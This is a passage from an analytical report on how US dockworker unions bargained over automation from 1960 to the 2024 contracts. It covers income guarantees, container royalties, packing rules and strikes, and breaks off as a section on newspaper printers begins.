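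Wages also complicate the comparison. An hour of longshore labor cost 29 percent more in 1965 than in 1960. This increase absorbed nearly all of the rise in productivity, so the labor cost of moving a ton fell only from $4.94 to $4.85. If wages would have risen as fast under the old rules, the employers still avoided a much larger labor bill. But if they granted part of the increase because productivity was rising, the workers received more of the gain than the fund alone provided. The parties never settled the matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) reports that the union suspected the association of hiding some productivity increases, while the association thought the union ignored the contribution of new capital.

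### What the fund paid by 1966

The feared loss of work did not happen. Tonnage grew by about a third between 1960 and 1965, slightly faster than output per hour, so longshoremen worked slightly more hours in 1965 than in 1960. Carlsson attributes much of the growth to the Vietnam War.

In 1966 the money for the income guarantee was still unspent and had grown with interest to $12.9 million. The parties paid it out as a bonus of $1,223 to each eligible man. At the union's request, the next agreement dropped the guarantee and put more money into retirement. This was reasonable after five good years, but it left the union without that protection just before containers arrived in large numbers. The guarantee was never put under strain, so the years to 1966 offer little evidence of how it would have worked.

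After the $11 million was set aside, about $18 million remained for retirement, disability and death benefits. That would have covered roughly 2,300 full retirement payments if it had been spent on nothing else. Weir says relatively few men collected because the average longshoreman died between 58 and 60. But the size of the fund alone would have kept the number fairly small, and Weir leaves out the death benefit, which went to the families of many men who did not live to retire.

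### Was it a fair price?

Longshoremen approved the agreement by about two to one. Younger men were the sharpest critics, and some called it an "old man's contract". A man of 30 had given up the same rules as a man of 60 but would wait decades for the retirement money, if it still existed by then. According to Carlsson, Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, objected that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited.

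Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director at the time, took part in the negotiations and later wrote a book defending the result. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) quotes his view that Harry Bridges, the union's president, wanted above all to preserve the ILWU as a strong union after years of political attack. Fairley also argued that the machines would have come even without the change in rules, but more slowly and perhaps with stoppages that badly hurt both sides.

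Weir recalls that union officials told the members much the same. They said automation had already taken away the members' power to resist, so they should give up their work rules while they could still get a good deal. Weir thinks this was false in 1960. Container shipping had barely begun, and until 1969 most jobs still involved handling cargo piece by piece. If he is right, the union could have kept its rules for some years longer, and it should have been able to get a better deal by threatening to do so. Fairley would answer that waiting also had drawbacks, and Keesling's account of coastal cargo moving to trucks and railroads gives this some support.

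Holding out may not have been easy. In Los Angeles, the one port where Weir found organized resistance, employers sent ships to other California ports and trucked the cargo to and from the city. Longshoremen in San Francisco and San Diego handled it without knowing about the fight. The union's leverage depended on the whole coast acting together, and Weir says the leaders who could have arranged this supported the employers.

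The critics had a stronger case about the pace of work. Much of the early gain seems to have come from heavier loads and fewer rests rather than from new machines, and men wrote complaints about "Bridges loads" on the walls of piers and warehouses. By 1963 Bridges was demanding that employers mechanize faster, to spare the men the heavy lifting. The shipping lines did not want to spend the money, so the union filed grievances, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the lines to provide more forklifts and winches. The union could enforce its protections, but this ruling came more than four years into an agreement of five and a half.

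The union got more money than it had first asked for. In April 1960 its delegates wanted another $3 million for the second contract year, and six months later they had $5 million a year until 1966, though they gave up more rules to get it. The payment was still small compared with what the employers saved, and the gap widened every year. The hours saved in 1965 were worth eight times that year's payment. Savings calculated by Keesling's method reached nearly $4.1 billion by 1977, almost all of it after the first agreement had expired. Nobody could have known that figure in 1960, and the rule changes were only one cause of it. But a union that sells a permanent change for a fixed sum over five and a half years has to bargain again for any share of later savings.

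## Did the Pacific Coast guarantees last?

The income guarantee of 1960 lasted less than six years. The five-year agreement of July 1966 dropped it and raised the lump sum for a retiring man from $7,920 to $13,000, according to Carlsson. Members liked this contract less than the first. According to FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, 42 percent of A men voted against it, and it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but won in San Francisco, where pensioners could vote.

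The retirement money then ran out. By July 1970 the fund was on course to be empty within a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). To get the retirement payment, men had to declare in writing that they would leave the industry by July 1, 1971. Disabled men now had to qualify for Social Security disability benefits and get certificates from two doctors. When the parties closed the fund in July 1971, the union estimated that it was about $890,000 short. The following February, the employers agreed to make up the difference as part of a strike settlement.

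### Steady men and container packing

By 1971 some employers had "steady men", skilled workers such as crane operators who worked almost exclusively for one company. Employers wanted to choose these men because the men knew the company's operations, while the union said the hiring hall should choose them. The practice probably also threatened the union's leverage. A company with its own crane operators depends less on the hall, and a man with steady work has less reason to strike for those without it.

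The dispute over steady men helped cause the 1971 strike and outlasted it. In October 1971, while a court order had suspended the strike, steady men in Los Angeles began resigning, and the employers refused to work any ship whose steady men did not report. A federal judge then found both the employers' association and two union locals in contempt, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972). In July 1972 an arbitrator let employers keep steady men but limited each man to 22 days a month and six days a week, still close to full-time work.

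The union did better in 1996, when it won a ban on bonus payments. The best known of these went to steady crane operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Employers valued the bonuses as an incentive. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *1996 Annual Report* (1996), they agreed to the ban because they had become convinced they could not get a contract otherwise.

The other quarrel was over packing containers away from the docks, which the 1960 agreement had not covered. In August 1969 the employers agreed that ILWU members would pack and unpack containers at stations on or beside the dock, and that ships would not load containers packed by anyone else. They also promised not to sign or renew subcontracts for this work. But the rule exempted containers filled at the factory, which were the vast majority. It covered mainly small shipments that had to share a container, and warehouse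 workers in the Teamsters union were already packing many of those. In April 1971 longshoremen in the San Francisco Bay Area refused to handle containers that other workers had packed.

### The strike of 1971–72

All 56 Pacific Coast ports closed on July 1, 1971, in the first coastwide strike in 23 years. The employers had offered A men a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week. The union wanted 40 hours for A men and 35 for B men, who had no claim on the 1960 guarantee. By early October the two sides had agreed on 36 hours for A men and 18 for B men. They still disagreed about the maximum the guarantee could cost the employers, and about steady men, crew sizes and packing.

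After dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts walked out on October 1, President Nixon invoked the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law under which a court can suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. In December the ILWU's members voted on the employers' last offer, as the act requires, and rejected it by 10,072 to 746. Their strike resumed on January 17, 1972. Nixon asked Congress to impose binding arbitration, but the parties reached a deal on February 8, before the bill became law. The strike had shut the ports for 134 days in all.

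The new contract ran for 17 months. It guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18 hours, and no longer required anyone to show that machines had caused the shortage of work. It capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year, or $100,000 a week. At the basic wage at the time, that would have supported about 590 A men with no work, out of some 15,000 union members.

Employers also agreed to pay a tax, an idea from the Atlantic coast, of $1 per long ton (2,240 pounds) on containers that workers outside the ILWU packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. The union wanted to spend the proceeds on further benefits, but the settlement put them first toward the cost of the guarantee, which would have saved the employers money. Only the remainder would have gone to the pension plan.

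The last 34 days of the strike seem to have added little, if anything, to the guarantee. The parties had agreed on the hours before the court order, and the Pacific Maritime Association recorded that its economic offer was essentially unchanged when the strike resumed. The first three months had achieved more, especially for B men.

### What the government took away

Nixon had imposed wage and price controls in August 1971, so the settlement needed approval from a federal Pay Board. On March 16, 1972, the Board voted 8 to 6 to reject it as too generous. It cut the first-year raise for longshoremen from 72 cents an hour to 42 cents. It also limited the first-year cost of the guarantee to 9.9 cents an hour, with any excess to come out of the next year's raise. At that rate, the cost could reach the $5.2 million ceiling only if each of the 15,000 members worked about 3,500 hours a year, so in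 practice the Board had lowered the ceiling a good deal.

According to the union, the employers accepted in principle that they owed the money the Board had cut. The union proposed that the employers hold it in a special account until controls ended, but the Board forbade this. After controls expired in April 1974, the employers argued that a side agreement on reopening the 1972 contract did not apply to its successor. The union stopped work for one day, and within a week the employers agreed to a raise of 30 cents an hour, the same amount the Board had cut.

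The packing rules did not recover. Freight forwarders, the companies that collect small shipments and arrange their transport, complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the container tax was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from using them. On May 15, 1972, the union and the employers announced that they were putting the revised contract into effect. The next day a federal judge ruled the tax illegal, along with the requirement that ILWU members do the packing near the ports and the ban on subcontracting to companies outside the employers' association. The parties went back to their 1969 rule, and in June a federal judge ruled against that too.

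The guarantee itself survived these rulings because it was the employers' promise to pay their own workers, and they were liable for it with or without the tax. The packing rules, however, also took work from forwarders and Teamsters, who had not signed the contract and could go to court. A union strong enough to get such a clause from an employer may still be unable to keep it.

### The guarantee since 1973

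The next contract, signed in early June 1973, added a ban on layoffs. The employers could reduce the registered workforce only through normal attrition, unless both sides agreed that unusual circumstances required further cuts. The contract also raised the annual limit on the guarantee to $6 million and released the money in weekly portions. If claims in any week exceeded that week's portion, everyone's payment shrank by the same percentage. Workers could recover the difference if money was left over at the end of 13 weeks.

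This plan still exists. The contract now in force, ILWU-PMA's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2022), describes its Pay Guarantee Plan as an extension of the one agreed in February 1972. The guarantee has changed as follows.

| Contract | Guaranteed pay per week | Limit on employers' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 hours for A men, if machines or new work practices reduced the work | $11 million over the whole agreement |
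| 1966 | None | – |
| 1972 | 36 hours for A men, 18 for B men | $5.2 million a year, before the Pay Board's cut |
| 1973 | 36 hours for A men, 18 for B men (up to 24 if money was left) | $6 million a year |
| 2022 | 40 hours for A workers and for B workers with five qualifying years, 32 for other B workers | $60 million in the first year, then $50 million a year |

To collect the guarantee, a worker must be available from Monday to Friday and must normally have worked at least half the average hours for his class in his port over the past year. New registrants must wait a year before they can collect. The plan pays the difference between the guaranteed amount and what the worker received, including unemployment benefits and any pension. If a local stops work in breach of the contract, every registered worker in that port loses the guarantee for the week. The plan does not cover steady men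 while their own employer guarantees their pay.

The limit has risen faster than inflation. In 2024 prices, $5.2 million in 1972 would be about $39 million. But the limit is small compared with the employers' wage bill, which was $2.5 billion in 2025 according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* (2025). A full year of funding for the guarantee would cover about one week of that payroll. The plan can support a port through a bad month, or a few hundred people whose jobs have disappeared. If work fell sharply along the whole coast, the percentage cuts would begin almost at once, and the 40-hour guarantee would be worth much less than it appears.

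The ban on layoffs also remains, in nearly the same words as in 1973, and it still applies only "during the term of the Agreement". Neither promise has ever bound the employers for longer than one contract and its extensions. Both have lasted half a century because the union has won them again at each renewal, so their survival is better evidence of the union's continuing leverage than of the strength of the original promises.

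### Machines in exchange for maintenance work

Employers tested that leverage in 2002, when they wanted to replace clipboards and other manual methods with bar-code scanners, GPS trackers and cameras that read container numbers. They locked the workers out, closing the ports for ten days. President George W. Bush obtained the first Taft-Hartley injunction in 30 years. The resulting six-year contract let employers bring in the new equipment, but any longshore work done with it had to go to longshoremen and stay on the dock. Nearly 90 percent of those who voted approved the contract.

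The 2008 contract acknowledged that robotic terminals would displace "traditional longshore work and workers". In return, the ILWU gained jurisdiction over the maintenance and repair of present and future cargo-handling equipment. The *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2002) had already covered maintenance, but it let employers keep using other workers or subcontractors wherever they had done so since 1978. The 2008 contract limited that exception to a list of named terminals.

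This agreement gave the union maintenance work that grows as employers install more machines, rather than a fixed sum like the one in the 1960 agreement. The union also kept some leverage, because an automated terminal cannot run for long without its mechanics. This exchange fits fairly well with the bargaining model in which an employer leaves itself partly dependent on its workers, although the employers may simply have thought maintenance a minor concession.

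The Coast Arbitrator, whom the union and the employers appoint jointly, has since interpreted the exchange. He described the maintenance work as "a huge gain for the Union", and said the union had agreed in return to reinforce the employers' right to use automated equipment. In another ruling he pointed out that the contract was explicit about robots replacing some equipment operators. Both statements come from the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019), which the association wrote to defend a member's automation project, so the selection is unlikely to be balanced. The association also stated that the union had never challenged the right to automate in arbitration.

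The project was at Pier 400 in Los Angeles, which APM Terminals operates. The contract gave the ILWU's Los Angeles local no veto, so the local appealed the building permit to the city's harbor commissioners. The association called this an attempt to get around the contract. Automated vehicles now move containers at the terminal.

In the 2022 contract the union won minimum crew sizes for terminals that automate in future. Each remote-control console must have two crane operators, who must work at the terminal. Terminals must also have one mechanic for every ship or rail crane, one for every two automated stacking cranes and one for every four automated guided vehicles. A terminal with 10 ship cranes, 60 stacking cranes and 40 guided vehicles would need at least 50 mechanics. Employers may still lay off mechanics below the minimum if cargo declines, and the rules do not apply to four terminals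 in Los Angeles and Long Beach that already had their own crewing agreements. Employers must also discuss any introduction of artificial intelligence with the union.

### Did automation reduce the work?

The employers' main evidence that automation did not reduce dockworkers' work is a study that their association, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), commissioned before the 2022 talks. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) compared the two terminals that had automated, TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal, with the others in the same harbor complex. Between 2015, the last year before automated operations began, and 2021, paid ILWU hours rose 31.5 percent at the automated terminals and 13.9 percent at the others, according to the PMA's summary (2022). Michael Nacht is a professor of public policy at Berkeley. Larry Henry founded a company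 that developed a system for managing container yards, according to The Maritime Executive's *PMA Study Highlights Port Automation Benefits Before Labor Talks*.

An ILWU official said the study hid job losses, according to the trade publication AJOT. The criticism has some merit, because total hours do not show how much labor each container needed. If a terminal handled 60 percent more containers with 31.5 percent more hours, for example, labor per container would have fallen by about 18 percent. Some of the extra cargo may also have come from neighboring terminals, which would then have needed fewer workers. The Long Beach terminal was not yet fully operational in 2020, according to USC Dornsife's *Automated Container Terminals*, so some of its growth came from opening new capacity.

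Measuring the effect on jobs requires an estimate of how much work the same cargo would have needed without the machines. The Port of Los Angeles (2014) made such a forecast for the TraPac terminal and put the loss at 160 longshore jobs, or 332,800 hours a year. If TraPac attracted cargo from other terminals until it was full, the loss could reach about 560 jobs, or 6 percent of longshore hours in the two ports. The port added that growth at terminals without automation might offset some or all of these losses.

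The forecast and the employers' study can both be right. Automation may have reduced the labor needed for a given amount of cargo while cargo grew fast enough to keep total hours rising. The employers' study does not rule out job losses from automation, but the forecast cannot establish how many jobs were actually eliminated because it was made before the automated terminals were in full use.

The Pay Guarantee Plan would do little about a loss of this size. The port calculated that 160 lost jobs, spread over 9,000 longshore workers, would reduce each worker's week by less than an hour. Someone whose week falls from 45 hours to 44 receives nothing from the plan. The loss would fall mainly on casual workers, who get the work that registered workers leave and have no guarantee, and on people who might otherwise have joined the register.

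### Cargo, jobs and the next contract

So far, growth in trade has done more than the guarantee to protect registered workers. In 1960 the coast's longshoremen moved about 20 million tons, by a measure that counted a ton of dry bulk as a fifth of a ton. By 2019 the employers were moving roughly a million tons a day. The measures differ, but even if all the 1960 cargo had been dry bulk, the year's total would have been only 100 million tons.

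The workforce shrank and then recovered. About 15,000 ILWU members went back to work after the strike in 1972, and the 1973 contract covered 13,000 dockworkers. According to the Pacific Maritime Association, employers had nearly 16,000 registered workers in 2025, 50 percent more than in 2002. That implies about 10,600 in 2002. These counts may not cover exactly the same groups, but they suggest a fall of around 30 percent over the three decades to 2002, which could have happened through attrition, without layoffs.

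Those who remain are well paid. Fully registered longshore workers with at least 2,000 paid hours averaged $225,848 a year, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). Such pay would be hard to explain if strikes on this coast had lost their force. The Pacific record is therefore a weak test of whether a guarantee can outlast the leverage that won it. It does suggest a union can keep renewing a guarantee while cargo is growing and ships still cannot be loaded or unloaded without its members.

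The last two full negotiations were slow. The parties settled the 2014 contract nearly eight months after the old one expired, with help from the mayor of Los Angeles and two members of the US cabinet. They signed the current one in June 2023, almost a year late. During those talks, the employers accused the union of causing ships to miss their departures by withholding lashers, the workers who secure containers on board. The Pacific Maritime Association's *News & Numbers* credits the acting US labor secretary, Julie Su, with helping to reach the deal.

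The contract expires on July 1, 2028, and either side can reopen it by giving 60 days' notice. The income guarantee and the ban on layoffs will then need renewing. So will the ban on machines that attach and remove the locking devices between containers, work that longshoremen do by hand under the cranes. The employers' right to automate is in the same contract, but the union would find it very hard to remove equipment that is already running.

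## What did Atlantic and Gulf Coast dockworkers secure?

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, was slower than the ILWU to give up its work rules. In 1960 it kept its standard gang of 20 men and made employers pay for using containers. It later won a guaranteed income in New York, a claim on packing work near the ports, and limits on automation.

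### The container royalty

Late in 1958, ILA members in New York refused to handle containers that other workers had filled away from the pier. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), they relented after the New York Shipping Association, which bargained for the port's employers, promised that containers would eliminate no jobs during the contract. The association later accepted that regular longshoremen deserved some compensation for lost work. In return, it wanted unrestricted use of containers and sole control over the number of men. The union refused. After a court suspended a strike in October 1959, the two sides signed a contract that kept the standard gang and left it to arbitration to decide what employers would pay for using containers.

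In November 1960, a month after the ILWU agreed to give up work rules in exchange for money, a three-man board set a container royalty for the ILA. Employers would pay it on each ton of cargo in containers that ILA members had not packed or unpacked. The rate was 35 cents on a conventional ship, 70 cents on a partly converted one, and $1 on a ship with more than two hatches or 40 percent of its space fitted for containers. The union's representative on the board voted against these rates, but the ILA had won a payment that would grow with container traffic, without accepting smaller gangs.

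The award covered only New York and expired with the contract in 1962. In 1964 the employers proposed abolishing the royalty but failed, and the union won a second royalty in 1971 and a third in 1977. The current contract for both coasts is the *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators. The contract puts six charges on each ton of containerized cargo.

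| Charge | Rate per ton | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First royalty (1960) | $1.00 | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Second royalty (1971) | $1.00 | Health plan for active and retired dockworkers |
| Third royalty (1977) | $1.00 | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Fourth royalty | $1.50 | The same health plan |
| Fifth royalty | $0.85 | Local health, vacation and holiday funds that run short |
| Freight station charge | $0.25 | Subsidies for packing stations that use ILA labor, and training |
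| Total | $5.60 | |

A shipping line pays $112, or $5.60 a ton, on a container with 20 tons of cargo, and $40 of that goes to dockworkers in cash. The total rate was $5.10 a ton until 2018, when it rose to $5.45, according to the Federal Maritime Commission.

The first royalty has never risen above $1 per ton. A dollar in 1960 was worth about $10.60 in 2024 prices, so the two cash royalties together now buy less than a fifth of what the first one bought in 1960. Dockworkers have been able to accept this because containers came to carry most general cargo and far fewer people share the money.

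Employers took back some of that growth. They set a tonnage limit and kept half the royalties on cargo above it, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The limit was probably in place by August 2013, when a settlement between the two sides defined "excess collections". The 2024 contract ended this arrangement, and dockworkers in each port now share all the money from the first and third royalties there, less expenses. They receive $2 million instead of $1 million for every million tons above the old limit. Labor Notes estimated that this could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker in the busiest ports. The union benefits too, because it takes 10 percent of royalty payments in dues but only 0.9 percent of ordinary pay.

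Under the contract, an irrevocable trust collects the royalty, and employers must raise an equivalent amount by other means if they ever become unable to pay it in its present form. Both protections last only as long as the contract does. Competition also limits what the union can charge. In Florida and Gulf ports, cargo to and from the Caribbean pays 55 cents a ton instead of the full amount, because the two sides feared losing the trade to carriers that don't use ILA labor.

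### New York's guaranteed income

The guarantee grew out of a fight over gang size. New York's employers asked for smaller gangs in 1962, and a 39-day strike ended with little more than an agreement to have the Department of Labor study the question. Two years later, the union indicated it might accept smaller gangs in return for a guaranteed annual wage. A neutral board recommended both, along with a limit on new entrants. On January 8, 1965, members voted down the resulting deal and went on strike. ILA officials blamed confusion about the terms and held meetings to explain them, and New York members approved the deal in a second vote on January 28.

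Employers began paying for the Guaranteed Annual Income (GAI) on April 1, 1966, the same day they got their first reduction in the general cargo gang, from 20 men to 18. The gang fell to 17 in October 1967. Anyone who had been paid for at least 700 hours in one year was guaranteed pay for 1,600 hours in the next. The plan paid the difference between that guarantee and the worker's combined wages, vacation and holiday pay, and unemployment benefits. Most of the benefit to workers came later.

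After another strike, New York raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours a year from April 1969, or 40 hours a week. At the basic wage of $4.00 an hour, it was worth $8,320, so a man who had received $5,000 from other sources would have been due another $3,320. In a 1986 appeals ruling, Judge Mahoney wrote that the plan was meant to relieve the widespread unemployment that containers had caused. Unlike the ILWU's pay guarantee, New York's apparently had no fixed limit on employers' costs at first, so employers there bore much more of the risk that work would disappear.

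Other ports were reluctant to match it. Philadelphia began at 1,300 hours and reached 1,800 in 1969. Baltimore also set 1,800 that year, and Hampton Roads in Virginia set 1,600. Boston agreed to 2,080 but excluded anyone hired after October 1, 1968.

Guarantees differed from port to port, which mattered because shipping lines could choose where to dock. In February 1984, disputes over the guarantee led to strikes in Philadelphia, Wilmington and Boston. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes* reported that guaranteed hours ranged from 2,080 in New York to none in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. The president of Philadelphia's employers' association, which had just won concessions on the guarantee, said of the lines' choice of port that "the bottom line is cost". An income guarantee in a single port can therefore drive away some of the ships whose cargo funds it, leaving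 the port with more idle men to pay and fewer tons of cargo to charge for them.

Employers also suspected that some people collected the guarantee without being ready to work. From the start, a man lost eight hours from his guarantee for each day he failed to report or refused a job. Boston raised the penalty with each offense, up to four days. The New York Shipping Association's *Collective Bargaining Agreement for the Port of New York and New Jersey*, which ran from 2004 to 2010, required dispatchers to telephone 60 clerks and checkers each morning to see whether they were available. Employers supplied ten of the names, choosing people whose availability they doubted.

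The same agreement made a joint board responsible for holding down, and eventually reducing, the charge that paid for the guarantee. The board could draft anyone eligible for the guarantee into a vacancy anywhere in the port. Payments stopped once a person's income from all sources equaled 1,900 hours' pay at the basic wage, compared with 2,080 hours' pay in 1969.

Even so, the guarantee had gained value after inflation. At the top basic wage of $27 in September 2004, 1,900 hours came to $51,300, while the $8,320 guaranteed in 1969 would have been about $43,000 in 2004 prices. The guarantee rose with wages because the union had set it in hours, whereas the royalty was set in dollars and lost most of its value per ton.

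The number of possible claimants was limited from early on. In 1966 New York and New Jersey changed their laws so that their joint Waterfront Commission could close the port's register to new longshoremen. It is less clear whether or when newly registered workers stopped qualifying for the guarantee. The 2004 agreement treated eligible workers as a distinct group but left the conditions for eligibility to the fund's own plan.

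A state law published by the New York State Senate still counts guaranteed-wage pay as work when the commission decides who may stay on the register. The coastwide contract, which runs to 2030, mentions a GAI fund in a passage on South Atlantic ports but sets no annual guarantee. Neither text establishes that anyone still collects the money. The contractual guarantee lasted at least 38 years, and most of the people it was meant for may now be dead.

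### Packing containers within 50 miles of a port

In 1968 the ILA asked for the exclusive right to pack and unpack containers away from the piers, except for those that manufacturers filled themselves. That December, employers offered its members the work of packing mixed loads within 50 miles of New York. The union refused, because freight forwarders in other ports could have sent their cargo through New York and taken work from longshoremen in those ports. In January 1969 the two sides agreed on a clause that protected the other ports as well.

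The Rules on Containers that grew out of this clause applied to containers belonging to the shipping lines. Longshoremen had to pack or unpack a container at the pier if an outside company would otherwise have done so within 50 miles of a port. A factory could still use its own employees to fill a container with its own goods. A shipping line that broke the rules owed damages, which eventually reached $1,000 per container.

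Truckers and companies that combined small shipments complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law. The Board ruled that the ILA was trying to take their work. In *NLRB v. ILA* (1980), the Supreme Court found that the Board should have started with the longshoremen's traditional work and considered how containers had changed it, rather than concentrating on the work that outsiders were doing away from the pier. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

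The Board then approved most of the rules but still objected to their use against some warehouses and against truckers who repacked containers near the pier. It argued that containers had eliminated this part of the longshoremen's work, leaving nothing to preserve. In 1985 the Supreme Court rejected that argument too, reasoning that workers seek such agreements precisely because a new technology threatens to eliminate their work. The Court held that if the purpose of an agreement is to preserve the workers' own work, harm to outsiders does not make it illegal.

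The union's victory was short-lived. Shipping lines had written the rules into their tariffs, the published terms on which they carry cargo, and this made the rules subject to shipping law. In 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission found that the rules discriminated unfairly among the lines' customers, and a federal appeals court upheld its order against the rules in 1988. The ILWU had lost similar rules in 1972, also after complaints from outsiders.

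An appendix to the current contract is still called "Rules on Containers", but USMX prints only four of the rules. The first two are missing, although a penalty clause still refers to them. According to another part of the contract, any chance of "reacquiring" packing work depends on having trained people at locally competitive pay, "without any restrictive rules". The freight station charge helps to pay for this by subsidizing stations that employ ILA members, so that they can compete with stations that don't. The union now needs this subsidy to keep some of the work it once had a contractual right to.

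The union also has some protection against another defeat in court. If a court or agency strikes down part of the agreement on container work in a port where the rules apply, either side can give 60 days' notice and renegotiate the whole contract. If they can't agree by then, the ILA may strike. The union could demand something else in place of the illegal rule, though a strike would not bring the rule back.

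### The strike of 2024 and the limits on automation

The ILA's previous contract expired on September 30, 2024. The next day its members began their first coastwide strike since 1977. City Journal, which is critical of the union, recalls that its president, Harold Daggett, had warned the month before, "I'll cripple ya." President Biden declined to seek a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, although business groups wanted one. After three days the employers had agreed to raise wages by 62 percent over six years, and the members went back to work under the old contract, which the two sides extended until January 15, 2025. Automation was still unsettled.

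Talks broke down again in November over new equipment. While they were suspended, Daggett met President-elect Trump, who publicly supported the union's opposition to automation. The sides reached an agreement in January, and Daggett gave Trump "full credit". Members ratified the contract on February 25 with nearly 99 percent in favor, according to Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025). It covers about 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

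The contract bars employers from developing fully automated terminals or using fully automated equipment to handle containers until September 30, 2030. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

Another clause bars employers from using "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical functions, which include recording cargo, planning ship loading and tracking containers in the yard. However, the next sentence lets employers bring appointment systems, new terminal software and scanners that read container numbers to a joint committee. The contract does not specify how much of a clerk's work such a system could do before the ban applied. The no-strike clause lists this provision among its exceptions, so the union can probably stop work over a breach.

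Employers have more freedom in the yard, where rail-mounted or rubber-tired cranes stack containers. Operators may run these cranes remotely, but they must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo going to or from ships and trucks. New cranes need at least one operator per machine whenever a terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time. If it serves only ships, the local union and employer negotiate the number of operators, and both national organizations must approve it.

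The minimum does not apply to rail-mounted cranes already in use, which keep their existing staffing. Labor Notes, writing before the text was public, had reported that these cranes would get extra jobs too. At the terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, operators lift and place containers by video, and employers can assign one person to several cranes. The Port of Virginia, which had 116 partly automated cranes, planned to add 36 more. The contract bans full automation but allows partial automation under conditions such as the staffing minimum, so the ILA overstates it in claiming "full protections against automation".

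For other new technology, an employer must notify the union before buying anything. The employer and the local union then have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections. If they fail, a joint national committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must issue a binding decision within 30 days after the hearings. An employer can therefore get a decision in about seven months, plus the time the hearings take. The union can delay equipment and bargain over the jobs, but it cannot permanently block a machine that the contract does not ban outright.

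The union can ask for an outside audit of any technology that has gone through this process. A terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. That is a modest sum for a large terminal, but the ILA may withhold labor if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation.

Labor Notes argues that employers want automation partly to make strikes less effective. If so, the ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes protects more than the operators' jobs. As long as someone has to sit in the crane, the union can stop a terminal from unloading ships. The Pacific Coast union accepted automation and secured the work of maintaining the machines, whereas the ILA has tried to keep its members in direct control of the cargo. Both approaches preserve leverage, but the ILA's ban expires in 2030, and its strength will depend on the union's ability to strike again.

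### The argument over productivity

The main economic objection to these limits is that ports pay for labor they don't need. Under the New York Shipping Association agreement of 2004, for example, employers had to hire 16 people for a standard container operation, including three operators for each crane in use. Ten of the 16 worked at any one time while the others were on relief. A rule that requires an operator for each new crane also reduces the savings from buying it, so terminals may invest less. Shipping lines pay the extra cost at first and can pass it on to importers and exporters.

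Employers were milder in public after the settlement. In *What Price for Labor Peace on the Docks?* (2025), Bowman quotes Matt Leach, the head of the terminal operator Ports America, who called the wage increase a "catchup" after a cheap contract and saw "a clear path" for terminals to use technology. Patrick Burgoyne of Logistec, another operator, said that a stoppage in one place now risked "shutting down a global network". Leach said that shipping lines control the employers' vote. The lines can pass the cost of higher wages on to their customers, but they cannot easily pass on the disruption from a strike, which helps to explain why they settled.

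The union replies that workers can use better equipment without being replaced by it. According to an appendix to the contract, crane operators with cameras, position sensors and systems that stop the load from swinging can work with two-inch gaps between stacks, a precision it calls "comparable to automation". Employers signed the appendix, but it gives no measurements to support this claim. The ILA also points out that the contract lets ports grow by stacking containers more densely, and the two sides jointly predicted that the new technology would create jobs.

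Outside evidence partly supports the union on speed. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, which makes it harder to blame slow American ports on a lack of automation. But automation might let a terminal move the same cargo at the same speed with fewer people, in which case limits on automation would still raise the terminal's costs. The ILA has accepted some labor savings, letting employers cut the container gang by two people in 1996 and by one more in 1998.

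### What later workers received

New York's dock workforce shrank from 35,000 in 1954 to about 8,000 in 1989 despite the royalty and the guarantee. In the contract year 1978–79, 11,065 longshoremen and checkers earned an average of $24,029, including guaranteed income, vacation and holiday pay. Capital & Main later put the number of longshoremen at 3,500, a tenth of the 1954 figure, though the counts may not cover the same occupations.

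Those who did enter the industry often started on worse terms. In New York in September 2004, the top basic wage of $27 went to people who had entered before December 1990. Later entrants were in separate wage bands based on when they started, so someone hired in 1991 could still be outside the top band 13 years later. New York dockworkers hired from October 1996 also received no credit in the main pension plan for work before October 2004. At the plan's new rate of $120 a month for each year of service, someone who had worked all eight years would receive $960 a month less in retirement. A separate savings plan may have made up part of this difference.

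The 2024 contract lets new workers catch up to experienced workers' pay in four years if they work at least 800 hours each year. A person who started in October 2024 earned $27 an hour, while an experienced colleague earned $45. Over the four years, at 2,000 hours a year, the new worker would earn $108,000 less.

The gap between starting pay and top pay will also widen before the contract ends. New workers started at 60 percent of the top rate in 2024. In the contract's last year, they will start at $30 an hour, slightly less than half the $63 experienced dockworkers will receive.

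## Did newspaper printers keep the lifetime jobs they were promised?

Dockworkers on both coasts won a minimum income for times when work was short. In 1974, newspaper printers in New York and Washington went further and won guaranteed jobs until they retired, resigned or died. Most of them appear to have kept those jobs or sold them back to the publisher. But at New York's *Daily News*, the guarantee ended in bankruptcy court after 18 years.

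### From blocking machines to allowing them

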